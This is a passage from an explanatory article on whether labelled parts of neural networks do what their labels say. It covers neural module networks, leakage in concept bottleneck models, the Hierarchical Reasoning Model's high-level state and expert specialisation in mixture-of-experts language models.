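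The objection is much stronger against carrying over the numbers. A Q of 0.4 leaves 69 connections each way between modules of 25 neurons, but about 111,000 between modules of 1,000. Spare capacity also depends on the task. Béna and Goodman chose 25 neurons because a network of that size could do the task with little capacity to spare. A model with billions of weights may still be short of capacity if it has to learn enough different things.

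It is unclear whether modules should specialise more or less as systems get larger. Large systems handle more varied material, and the experiment with separate sets of letters suggests that variety encourages specialisation. But Mittal and colleagues found that learned assignments got worse as the number of rules increased. Finding out whether a large system's modules have specialised therefore requires measuring them.

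### What wiring does guarantee

Wiring can settle some claims without any measurement, because a part cannot use information that never reaches it. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, makes this precise. Let X be some fact about the world, Y everything that a part receives, and Z the part's output. If Z depends on X only through Y, then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

I(X; Y), the mutual information between X and Y, is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. A part's output can't contain more information about X than its input did, however sophisticated the part is.

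Suppose that one of Béna and Goodman's modules received its own digit and exactly one bit from the other module, and that the two digits were independent. One bit can only sort the ten equally likely digits into two groups, so the module's best guess at the other digit would be right 20 percent of the time, or 0.11 on the probing scale. If both modules recognised their own digits perfectly, the network's specialisation would be at least 0.89, however the network was trained.

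A single connection doesn't impose this limit, because it carries a number rather than a bit. Ten levels of activity would be enough to identify the digit, and the level can change at each time step. The number of connections therefore only loosely limits how much information a module can get from its neighbours. To set a strict limit, designers have to remove the connection or restrict the values it can carry.

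The inequality also covers information that arrives indirectly. If the two digits were always the same, a module that received only one would still have complete information about the other. A module that scores job applications may be able to infer an applicant's sex from a first name, even if it never receives the applicant's sex directly. Showing that a module cannot use a fact therefore requires showing that its inputs together carry no information about that fact.

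The way modules are connected can prevent a module from doing only the job its label describes. In Bahdanau and colleagues' chain, the second module receives the picture only through the first. If the first module passed on only the position of its own object, the second could not find the other object. For the network to answer correctly, the first module has to pass on information about other objects too, so it can't be purely a detector for the object it was given. In the tree, each object module has its own access to the picture, so each could detect only its own object, but the layout doesn't guarantee that it will.

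The same reasoning applies to the translator and checker. Suppose an engineer stops the checker from receiving the English sentence x, so that the final text y depends on x only through the translator's draft d. Then I(x; y) ≤ I(x; d). If the system still translates well, it needs the translator module, but the draft still doesn't have to be in French.

Most current language models have few such limits, because each layer receives what all the earlier layers have added. One limit is that a model that generates text from left to right has no connections from later words back to earlier ones, so its activity at the tenth word cannot depend on the eleventh. That activity can still contain a very good prediction of the eleventh word, because the first ten are evidence about what comes next.

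## Do modules named for a task carry out that task?

Béna and Goodman had to work out a natural division of labour before they could test for one. Other designers state the division by naming modules "find" and "count" or by training units to report concepts such as "bone spurs". They do this partly so that people can follow a system's reasoning by reading the labels. Researchers have checked such labels in neural module networks, concept bottleneck models and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. In all three designs, the whole system can answer correctly even when a module doesn't do what its label describes, so correct answers are poor evidence that the labels are accurate.

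### Find, filter and count

A neural module network turns a sentence into a small program and runs it with learned modules. Andreas and colleagues introduced the design in 2016. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The find module should locate every dog in the picture, and the filter module should keep only the black ones. The count module then counts both sets, and the sentence is true if the counts are equal. For a picture of one black dog and one brown dog, the counts should be 2 and 1, so the answer should be "false".

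*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether modules carry out the tasks they are named for, which they must do if the program is to explain the network's answer. In one example, a picture showed two dogs, only one of them black. A basic network correctly answered "false", but its `find` module had missed one of the dogs. Subramanian and colleagues think that `find` had taken over the task of `filter` and was looking for black dogs. On its own, that mistake would have made the counts of dogs and black dogs both 1 and the answer "true", so later modules must have compensated for it.

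The study measured "module-wise faithfulness", its term for how closely each module's outputs match those its label calls for. An object detector first proposed boxes around things in the picture, and each module gave every box a probability. Annotators drew the correct boxes for each step of the program in 536 examples. The network received correct programs, so misreading a sentence could not cause any errors.

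Each module's score depends on precision, the share of its chosen boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct objects that it chose. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A module that chose every box would find all the dogs, so its recall would be 1. But if only one box in ten contained a dog, its precision would be 0.1 and its F1 would be 0.18.

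The basic network judged whether sentences were true of pairs of photographs, and it was right 71.2 percent of the time. LXMERT, a similar network without modules, was right 71.7 percent of the time. Dividing the work into modules therefore barely reduced accuracy, but the modules' average F1 was only 0.11. The highest possible F1 was 0.89, because the detector's boxes didn't always fit the objects.

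This average includes sentences the network got wrong and may include some it guessed correctly, but neither explains such a low score. Guessing is right about half the time, so a network that worked out 42 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would be right about 71 percent of the time. If its modules carried out their tasks on just those 42 percent, they would score nearly 0.4.

### Why the modules took over each other's work

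Subramanian and colleagues traced part of the problem to the count module. In the basic network, count received a description of what was in each box as well as the probabilities from the earlier modules, and it was flexible enough to learn to recognise dogs by itself. The find and filter modules are trained only on feedback from the final answer, which reaches them through count, so they then got little feedback that would improve them. In one example, find gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but count still produced the correct number, three.

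One remedy is a count module that can only add up the probabilities it receives. The earlier modules then have to perform their own tasks, but the counts are inaccurate. The module counts two overlapping boxes around one dog as two dogs, and twenty boxes with a 5 percent probability each as one dog even when there is none. Subramanian and colleagues also tried a compromise, a module with fewer than 300 adjustable weights. It learned to discount overlapping and improbable boxes but had no access to their contents.

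The words that the modules received caused a different problem. Modern language networks represent each word by numbers that also reflect the words around it. In "red car", the numbers for "car" may already include the information that the car is red. A find module that receives only "car" can then select just the red cars, which is the filter module's task. When one network searched for llamas, its find module selected none of those in the picture, presumably because the numbers for the word also reflected the word "eating" and these llamas weren't eating. Blanking out the other words before computing the numbers solved this.

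Subramanian and colleagues also trained find and filter in advance on other pictures for which the correct boxes were known. The table gives the results of these changes:

| Network | Correct answers | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count module that only adds | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Compromise count module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Compromise, with isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
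| Compromise, with advance training | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Compromise, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The last network was 2.5 percentage points less accurate, but its modules matched their labels much better. The find module's score improved most, from 0.12 to 0.52. The score for the relocate module, which moves attention from one object to a related one, fell from 0.27 to 0.21. Relocate's targets are often small and hard to draw boxes around, so its scores are less reliable than those for find.

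A module may also do extra work because the program has no other module for it. Subramanian and colleagues studied this in networks that answered questions about written passages, many of them reports of American football games. To find the longest touchdown, a program should find all the touchdowns and then select the one with the largest number. Without a module for selecting the largest number, the program is just "find touchdowns", and the find module has to select the longest one too. They measured faithfulness as an error score, and removing the sorting and comparison modules worsened it from 6.5 to 8.4.

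One version of the network included an all-purpose module that could extract the answer directly from the passage, skipping every intermediate step. Whenever the network used this module, the other modules got no training from that question. Removing the all-purpose module improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the network's F1 for answers from 63.5 to 60.8.

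Direct supervision produced the most encouraging result. When Subramanian and colleagues also trained the modules that find numbers and dates on approximations of their correct outputs, the error score fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and the score for the network's answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The find and filter modules improved too, although they didn't receive this extra supervision. So a module's label can be misleading because the module lacked suitable training examples, even when a network with correctly labelled modules would work just as well.

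### Familiar objects and new questions

A module may do its job on some inputs and not on others. Even after the improvements, the "find" module scored 0.71 for dogs but only 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. Dogs are common in the training pictures, while safety pins are rare. Someone who checked the module only on dogs would greatly overestimate how well its label describes it.

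Subramanian and colleagues found mixed evidence that networks with faithful modules handle new combinations of steps better. For the photographs, they kept long programs, programs with several filters, or certain pairs of modules out of training. Faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. For the written passages, they trained networks on questions that asked for a maximum or whether one number was greater than another, then tested them on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3.

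These results may conflict less than they seem. A module that picks the smallest number works only if earlier modules supply the right numbers, which the extra supervision trained them to do. The most faithful network for photographs scored only 0.47, so many of its steps were wrong even on familiar programs. A flexible count module may also correct some errors from earlier steps, including on new programs.

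Other module networks have failed in similar ways. Berlot-Attwell (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, reviews a test called CLOSURE, which rearranges familiar steps into new kinds of question. One network failed it even when the experimenters supplied the correct programs, which suggests that its modules didn't do the same job in a new order. A network whose modules passed each other much smaller packets of information did almost perfectly, except on one kind of question. Berlot-Attwell points out that its modules also shared weights and had direct access to the picture, so we can't tell from this test which of these differences mattered.

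Some module networks avoid this problem for some of their modules by using fixed operations instead of learned ones. In one design that Berlot-Attwell describes, the module for "and" takes two attention maps over the picture and keeps the smaller value at each point. It has no weights to train, so we can be certain what it computes, although the maps it combines come from learned modules and may be wrong.

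### Concepts that carry more than their names

In a concept bottleneck model, the labels describe pieces of information rather than operations. Koh and colleagues proposed the design in 2020. One part of the model, g, examines an input x, such as an X-ray, and gives a score to each concept on a list, such as "bone spurs present". Another part, f, receives only these scores and predicts the answer:

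ĉ = g(x), and then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Unlike the find module in a basic neural module network, g is trained on the correct output for each concept. A doctor can also make an intervention, which means correcting a score that looks wrong so that f updates its answer. Because f uses only these scores, the hope is that the concepts explain its answer.

The scores are usually decimals, however, and a decimal can hold more than a yes or a no. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a model that has to tell cats from dogs but has only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true concepts are useless for this task. But suppose g gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

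| Photograph | Fur | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Every score is correct, since each is close to 1 and each animal has fur and a tail. Yet f can identify the animal perfectly by checking which score is higher. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that a labelled channel carries information its label doesn't describe.

Correcting the scores can then make the model's answers worse. If a person changes the dog's fur score from 0.90 to 1, it becomes higher than the tail score and the model answers "cat". If the person also sets the tail score to 1, the scores are equal and the model has no basis for choosing between the two answers. Both corrections are accurate, but they erase the information that f was using to choose its answer.

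Training can reward such a code. When designers train both parts together, the loss is usually the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, where λ is a number the designers choose. A standard measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability given to something true. The concept error would be about 0.10 if both concepts were scored at 0.95, and it is about 0.16 with the scores in the table. The code therefore adds only about 0.05 to the concept error, before multiplying by λ. It can reduce the answer error from ln 2, or about 0.69, almost to zero, because f no longer has to guess between two animals.

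### One concept almost as good as ten

If a bottleneck works, taking away concepts should make the answers worse. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* with about 36,000 knee X-rays. The models graded arthritis severity, and doctors had supplied ten relevant concepts. The researchers trained models that each had only one of these concepts and compared each model with an "oracle" that predicted the grade from that concept's true value.

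Oracles that predicted the grade from one true concept had typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Models that learned the concept and the grade together had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50. This is better than the true concept alone allows, so their concept scores must have carried other information about the grade. Using all ten concepts lowered these models' error only slightly, to 0.42, even though an oracle with all ten true concepts had an error of just 0.16.

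Models whose two parts were trained separately, with f trained on the true concepts, had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to the oracles'. This suggests that the leakage came mostly from training the parts together, the approach Koh and colleagues had favoured.

Margeloiu and colleagues also looked at which parts of a photograph affected the concept scores in a model that identified birds. The score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not depend on the leg. This happened even when the model's parts were trained separately. They warn that their methods for tracing a score back to the image may be unsuitable for this purpose.

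In the bird dataset, every bird of a species has the same concept labels, even if a wing or leg is hidden in the photograph. A model can therefore get a raven's wing colour right by identifying the bird as a raven. That would reverse the order in the diagram, where the model is supposed to predict the species from the concepts. It would be a sensible way to predict the labels the designers supplied, but the concept scores would no longer show which features the model had detected in the photograph.

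Havasi and colleagues found an extreme case using the same birds. With λ at 0.01, a jointly trained model named the right species 82.1 percent of the time but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1 percent of photographs. Each concept could still have been right most of the time, because getting all 112 right together is a strict standard. If each were right 94 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all 112 would be right in only about 0.1 percent of photographs. With λ at 0.1, the model got all the concepts right in 47.9 percent of photographs and was no worse at naming species.

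More damaging evidence comes from interventions in which Havasi and colleagues supplied correct concepts to the trained models. This should have helped, but jointly trained models with decimal scores quickly got worse, and they still made mistakes after receiving every correct concept. The labels were therefore unreliable when a person stepped in to correct the system, which is the situation they were meant for.

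### Leakage without an incentive

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can happen even when g is trained first, without any information about the final task. They used handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer for both concepts was always no. They trained g on the concepts and froze it, then trained f to tell from g's two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true concepts would give 50 percent accuracy, but f got 69 percent.

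The scores leaked extra information as a side effect of reporting confidence, which depends on how far an input lies from the classifier's boundary. Some digits look more like a 4 than others do, so the two scores roughly located each digit relative to the others, and odd and even digits tended to be in different places.

Mahinpei and colleagues set an artificial task in which a model had to say whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no facts were true. They labelled only two of the facts. The third decides the answer only when those two disagree. The score was how often a model ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, and the best possible score using only the two labelled facts was 0.875. A jointly trained model with two concept units scored 0.999, so it was passing the third fact through units named for the other two.

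Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unlabelled unit, which could have carried the missing fact and kept it out of the labelled units. After training, the spare unit often failed to match the missing fact, and it sometimes carried information about the labelled facts instead. They also tried a method that removes correlations between the concept representations. In these models, any of the concepts could still be predicted from any of the representations, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

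Rounding each score to yes or no seems to be a more reliable fix. In the fur and tail example, rounding turns all four scores into 1, which removes the code. Havasi and colleagues recommend rounding, but it usually makes a model less accurate, and they identify two reasons for this.

One reason is that g normally predicts each concept separately, so it may predict both fur and scales even though no animal has both. Havasi and colleagues had g predict the concepts one at a time, using its earlier predictions to make later ones. This raised the share of bird photographs with every concept right from 68.0 to 81.4 percent, and the share with the right species from 79.5 to 81.7 percent. The species result is close to the 82.7 percent achieved by the best model with decimal scores.

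The other reason is that the list of concepts may be incomplete. Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no units to carry what the named concepts leave out. Users can turn it off when they need an answer based only on the named concepts. They also estimate how complete the list is:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The numerator is the information that the concepts c carry about the answer y, and the denominator is the information that c and the input x together carry about y. If C is 1, the input adds no information about y beyond what the concepts carry. If C is well below 1, the model has to use something other than the concepts or lose accuracy.

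Rounding limits each concept to one bit, but a long list of concepts can still hold far more information than the task needs. Identifying one of 200 bird species takes fewer than eight bits, and 112 rounded concepts can hold up to 112. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about images of digits. Rounding works best when g is also trained separately on true concepts, because training then doesn't reward using the spare capacity as a code.

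### Measuring leakage

Leakage doesn't lower a model's accuracy, so it is easy to miss. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classified people as male partly by encoding a basketball team's name in the concept "young". The paper tests for leakage by training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted concepts. If the second classifier is more accurate, the predicted concepts must contain extra information.

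Other measures compare quantities of information. A concept leaks information about the answer if:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here Cᵢ is the true concept, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it and Y is the answer. In the example with fur and tail, the true value of "fur" carries no information about whether an animal is a cat or a dog, but the fur score carries one bit if the two animals are equally common. A similar comparison can detect one concept leaking information about another.

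These quantities are hard to calculate for representations with many numbers, so researchers estimate them. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested such a measure on artificial data where they could control the leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the kind of classifier they used for the estimate.

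A low leakage score doesn't show that a model's labeled concepts explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared how much the concepts in four designs leaked about the answer. Three designs scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth scored 0.0017. The fourth design's concepts leaked almost nothing because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A measure of leakage is therefore useful only alongside a test of whether changing the concepts changes the answer.

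*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) sets out a stricter standard from information theory. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it contains no other information. The usual concept loss encourages sufficiency but not minimality. The scores in the cat and dog example are sufficient, because they correctly indicate fur and a tail, but they aren't minimal.

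### Is some leakage harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. In practice, lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate, and people are unlikely to use it. The paper proposes allowing "benign leakage", in which a representation has one part for the named concept and a separate part for any other information needed to produce the answer. An intervention changes only the first part.

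Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that encourages the model to use corrected concepts as well as its own predictions. During training, the method replaces the model's concepts with the true ones and penalises wrong answers.

The main example is bird identification with only 22 concepts. The leaky model had these concepts and 500 unlabelled units, while the model with little leakage had only the concepts. The leaky model was right 73.3 percent of the time and the other 47.6 percent, though they predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting its concept predictions also made the leaky model more accurate, so leakage doesn't have to ruin a model's response to corrections.

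Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily for each species. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average, about the same as two low-leakage models that started from different random weights. Without the added loss term, the overlap was 2.01. This is good evidence that the leaky model used the named concepts sensibly. But we learn little from it about the other 500 units, which could have a large combined effect even if each has a small weight. The 22 named concepts alone could not account for the leaky model's extra 26 percentage points of accuracy.

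Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete, whether it leaks or not. This confuses explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer. A model that uses only 22 concepts can't explain why the bird belongs to its species if the deciding feature isn't among them, but those concepts do explain the model's answer, even if it is wrong. In the leaky model, a user who reads the concepts may miss the information that decided the answer.

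Which model is better depends on what the labels are for. Someone who wants accurate answers and the ability to correct them may reasonably prefer the leaky model. But checking that a decision didn't depend on a forbidden fact requires knowing what information the other 500 units carry.

### The planner in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The labels in Wang and colleagues' Hierarchical Reasoning Model are harder to test, because nobody has a list of correct outputs for "planning". Each module keeps a state, a list of numbers that it updates as it works. If z_L is the low-level state and z_H the high-level one, the updates are:

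z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once every T steps

The network computes its final answer from z_H, the high-level module's state. Wang and colleagues describe the low-level module as handling "rapid, detailed computations", but the two modules have the same architecture and size. They differ only in how often they update, what inputs they receive and whether the final answer is computed from their state.

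Wang and colleagues did find that training made the modules different. They measured how many directions each state varied in, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the amount of variation in direction i. If a state varies equally in three directions, the ratio is 9/3, or 3. If the amounts are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction. On Sudoku puzzles, the trained network's ratio was 89.95 for the high-level state and 30.22 for the low-level state. In an untrained network, the two ratios were almost equal, at 40.75 and 42.09.

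Wang and colleagues compare this with the mouse brain, where areas involved in more complex processing also vary in more directions. They acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. It shows that the modules came to do different things, but a module can vary in more directions without planning. The high-level ratio also rose as they included more puzzles, while the low-level ratio did not. We would expect the same rise from a state that only stored the current answer, since every puzzle has a different answer.

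### What the network scores without a hierarchy

Much of the attention to the model came from its score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from two or three pairs of grids and applying it to a new grid. The model scored 40.3 percent with 27 million weights. According to Wang and colleagues, this was more than twice the score of an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, in the same training setup. But by their description, their model had both the hierarchy and a mechanism for deciding how many times to repeat its computation, so the comparison can't show how much the hierarchy contributed by itself.

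ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) examined the design part by part to find out. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also tested the model on puzzles it keeps private. The model scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a summary of the work. The original score came from different puzzles, but the summary treats these results as roughly confirming it.

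ARC Prize found that the hierarchy made little difference compared with a transformer of similar size. A substantial part of the performance came from an outer loop that runs the network repeatedly, starting each run from the states the last one produced. During training, Wang and colleagues compared the answer with the correct one after every run, so the network learned to improve an imperfect answer. This loop would be just as useful with one module as with two.

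The result fits the finding in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that an enlarged low-level module alone did about as well as the original network. Neither experiment shows what the high-level module does in the original network, but together they remove one argument for the label. That argument was that the network's success would be hard to explain unless one of its modules was planning.

### A different description of the same states

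Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model keeps the two states but updates both with a single network. Since the same weights do both jobs, the network can't contain one module for planning and another for detailed computation. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that the model has 5 to 7 million weights and scores 44.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1. It is smaller than Wang and colleagues' model and scores slightly higher.

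The paper that introduced it, *Less is More* (2025), also describes the states differently. The high-level state z_H is "simply the current (embedded) solution", and z_L is a working state that helps improve it. On a Sudoku puzzle, converting z_H into digits gives a recognisable solution, but converting z_L does not. The paper concludes that no hierarchy is needed and that the network only has to store the question, its current answer and some of the work that led to it. Using more or fewer than two states made its Sudoku answers less accurate.

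Wang and colleagues' own pictures are consistent with this, because the high-level state could be read as a draft answer throughout the run. To see how their network worked, they updated that state at each step and converted it into an answer. On mazes, the early answers seemed to include several routes, and the network then dropped the blocked or inefficient ones. On Sudoku, it seemed to try digits and backtrack.

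*Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) explains why the states would develop these roles. Only z_H produces the answer, so training pushes it directly towards valid answers. The other state affects the loss only by changing z_H, so it can become a scratchpad. This explanation depends on where the designers attached the output, not on how slowly the high-level module updates.

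The total score is also a poor guide to what happens inside the smaller model. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that much of its reported score depends on solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote. Wang and colleagues also used this method, with 1,000 copies. The voting happens outside the network, so its contribution to the score can't be attributed to any module.

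The new description is better supported than "planning", because anyone can convert z_H into an answer and look at it. But reading an answer from z_H doesn't rule out that it also holds something else. Calling z_L a "reasoning" state needs its own evidence too, since failing to convert z_L into a solution shows only that it isn't a solution. Both descriptions of z_H can fit when the task is a maze, where the answer is a route and a draft of a route can reasonably be called a plan. They differ for Sudoku, because a half-finished grid of digits isn't a plan for finishing it.

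Activation patching could help show what the original high-level module holds. Suppose a researcher finds two different high-level states that both convert to the same half-finished Sudoku grid. Partway through a run, the researcher swaps one for the other and leaves the low-level state unchanged. If z_H holds only the current solution, the network should continue as before. If the network then fills in different squares, z_H also holds something that the grid doesn't show, which could be a plan.

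## Do the experts in mixture-of-experts models have separate specialities?

Unlike the planner in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which its designers named, the experts in most mixture-of-experts models have only numbers. But the word "expert" is still a label for all of them, and it suggests that one handles medicine, another handles law, and the router sends each question to the expert for its subject. In 2026, several groups tested this idea on large models, and their results seem to contradict one another.

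### How the layer works

In most language models, a feed-forward network follows each attention layer and processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with a router and its experts.

The router reads the token's hidden state x, a list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the model. It multiplies x by a table of learned weights W to get one score per expert. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

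s = Wx, and then gᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Only the k experts with the largest shares run. The layer's output is the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by its share:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts

Here is one token passing through an invented layer with four experts and k = 2. Its hidden state is (2, 1).

| Expert | Router weights | Score | Share | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.64 | Yes |
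| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0.09 | No |

Some models rescale the chosen experts' shares so that they add up to 1, which gives 0.73 and 0.27 here. Suppose expert 1 outputs (0.1, 0) and expert 2 outputs (0, 3). The layer's output is then about (0.07, 0.81). Expert 2 contributes about 11 times as much as expert 1, even though the router gave it the smaller share.

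Real layers have many more experts. OLMoE, a small open model, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses 8 of them per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and also uses 8. Every layer has its own router and experts, so a single token passes through 384 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Even if the model had specialists, "the medical expert" would have to be a group of them spread over many layers.

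Without intervention, training tends to rely on a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Designers usually prevent this with load balancing, most often by adding a term to the loss that penalises uneven use. This term does not depend on subject matter, and it may even discourage experts from specialising by subject. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) points out that a single text usually stays on one subject. If each training update uses a small batch of mostly legal texts, the router can use all the experts equally only by spreading legal tokens across all of them.

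Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a mathematical version of this argument. They write the hidden state of token i as hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is what all the tokens have in common and ξᵢ is what is particular to token i. They prove, for a simplified loss and small scores, that a balanced router must give every expert nearly the same score for μ. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the shares nor the ranking, so μ has almost no effect on which experts the router chooses. In a batch of legal texts, μ would include the fact that they are legal.

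This may explain an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which models trained with balancing over small batches lost their specialisation by topic. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick did not train models to test the explanation, but they found that the router of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained with a balancing loss, suppresses the shared part of the hidden states in its deeper layers. The routers of two models trained without such a loss don't suppress it, but those models were also trained with a different optimiser, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of balancing.

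### An older word for a different thing

In 1991, Jacobs and colleagues used "expert" for separate networks that each learned to handle some of the training examples, with a gating network to choose between them. They designed this system to divide up the task. Shazeer and colleagues designed the modern mixture-of-experts layer in 2017 to reduce the computation that very large networks need, by using only a small part of the model for each token. An expert in a current model receives one token at one layer, rather than a whole example as in the 1991 design.

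Researchers looking for specialities in the newer models mostly counted which tokens went to each expert. Mixtral's developers found no obvious patterns by topic in that model, an early open one of this kind, but other researchers reported that text on different subjects went to different experts.

Counts of which tokens the router sends to each expert can't show what the experts compute. If all the experts in a layer were exact copies of one another, the router could still send medical tokens to some and legal tokens to others, and the counts would show sharp specialisation. Csordás and colleagues' network had two separate adders, a real case of separate parts doing the same job.

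A count also gives every visit equal weight, even though a chosen expert's output may be close to zero, like that of expert 1 in the invented layer. For this reason, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, measure an expert's activity by the size of what it adds to the token's state, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖.

What the counts do reflect is the arrangement of the hidden states. Because the router only multiplies by fixed weights, two tokens with similar states must get similar scores:

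‖Wa − Wb‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖a − b‖

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick confirmed this in five models. They say in their abstract that similar states are necessary and sufficient to explain similar routing, but their plots show that tokens with very different states often got similar scores, so similar states aren't necessary. The model may therefore represent two texts differently even if they use the same experts.

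This geometry and domain expertise are compatible explanations, although the paper's title contrasts them. Texts on different subjects tend to have different hidden states, which the router then sends to different experts, so subject matter can affect routing through the geometry.

### Do different subjects use the same experts?

The strongest evidence against specialisation by subject comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They gave OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, which they grouped into nine domains such as mathematics, biomedicine and law. For every layer and domain, they listed the *k* experts with the highest average share, where *k* is the number of experts the model uses per token. They compared the lists in pairs, dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on either.

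The average score was about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs of domains must have had the same list or differed by one expert. Random lists of eight from 64 experts would score about 0.07.

Wang, Xu and colleagues call the experts that rank high in nearly every domain a "standing committee". Each layer had one to five of them, and in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5 percent of the total share. The model's designers had included two additional experts that process every token, so that the others would be free to specialise, but the committee still appeared among the others.

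By default, however, they read the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, and at that point the model has to prepare to output an option. The overlap may therefore reflect this shared task rather than how the model processed the content of the questions.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give an example of how much routing can differ between reading a prompt and writing an answer. While gpt-oss-20b read a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, it used almost identical experts for both in its later layers. Once it began to answer the exam question, the experts it used diverged from those for the passage. In a related test, the researchers kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in the last one or two layers. This barely affected how well the model predicted the words of prompts, but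 it made predictions much worse when the text included answers. A test on prompts alone would have suggested that the other 20 experts hardly mattered. The researchers did not find a comparable drop in a model that doesn't write out its reasoning, so the effect may be limited to some kinds of model.

Wang, Xu and colleagues checked for a committee on 1,000 web texts in ten languages and again found small groups of experts with a large share of the routing, but the members were mostly different. In the 14 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite for which their tables list committees on both kinds of text, only 8 of the 28 members on web text were also members in the same layer on exam questions. That is many more than chance would produce, but the committees still seem to depend on the kind of text rather than form a fixed core used for every input.

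Switching off the committee in a single layer cut DeepSeek-V2-Lite's share of correct answers from 39 percent to 12, 9 and 3 percent in each of the three layers that the paper highlights, and the model failed to answer more than a third of the questions. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare this with switching off random experts or others that the router used equally often. In the worst case, only about one in 20 of the answers the model did give was right, while guessing among four options would get one in four. A model that had only lost its knowledge would do no worse than guessing, so switching off the committee probably disrupted something more general, such as putting an answer into the required form.

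They also propose that the committee handles reasoning and grammar while other experts supply specialist knowledge. Their evidence is that words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to committee members in at least three domains, while technical terms rarely did. But the name of a chemical seldom appears in three domains, so it could hardly have met this criterion even if committee members handled it.

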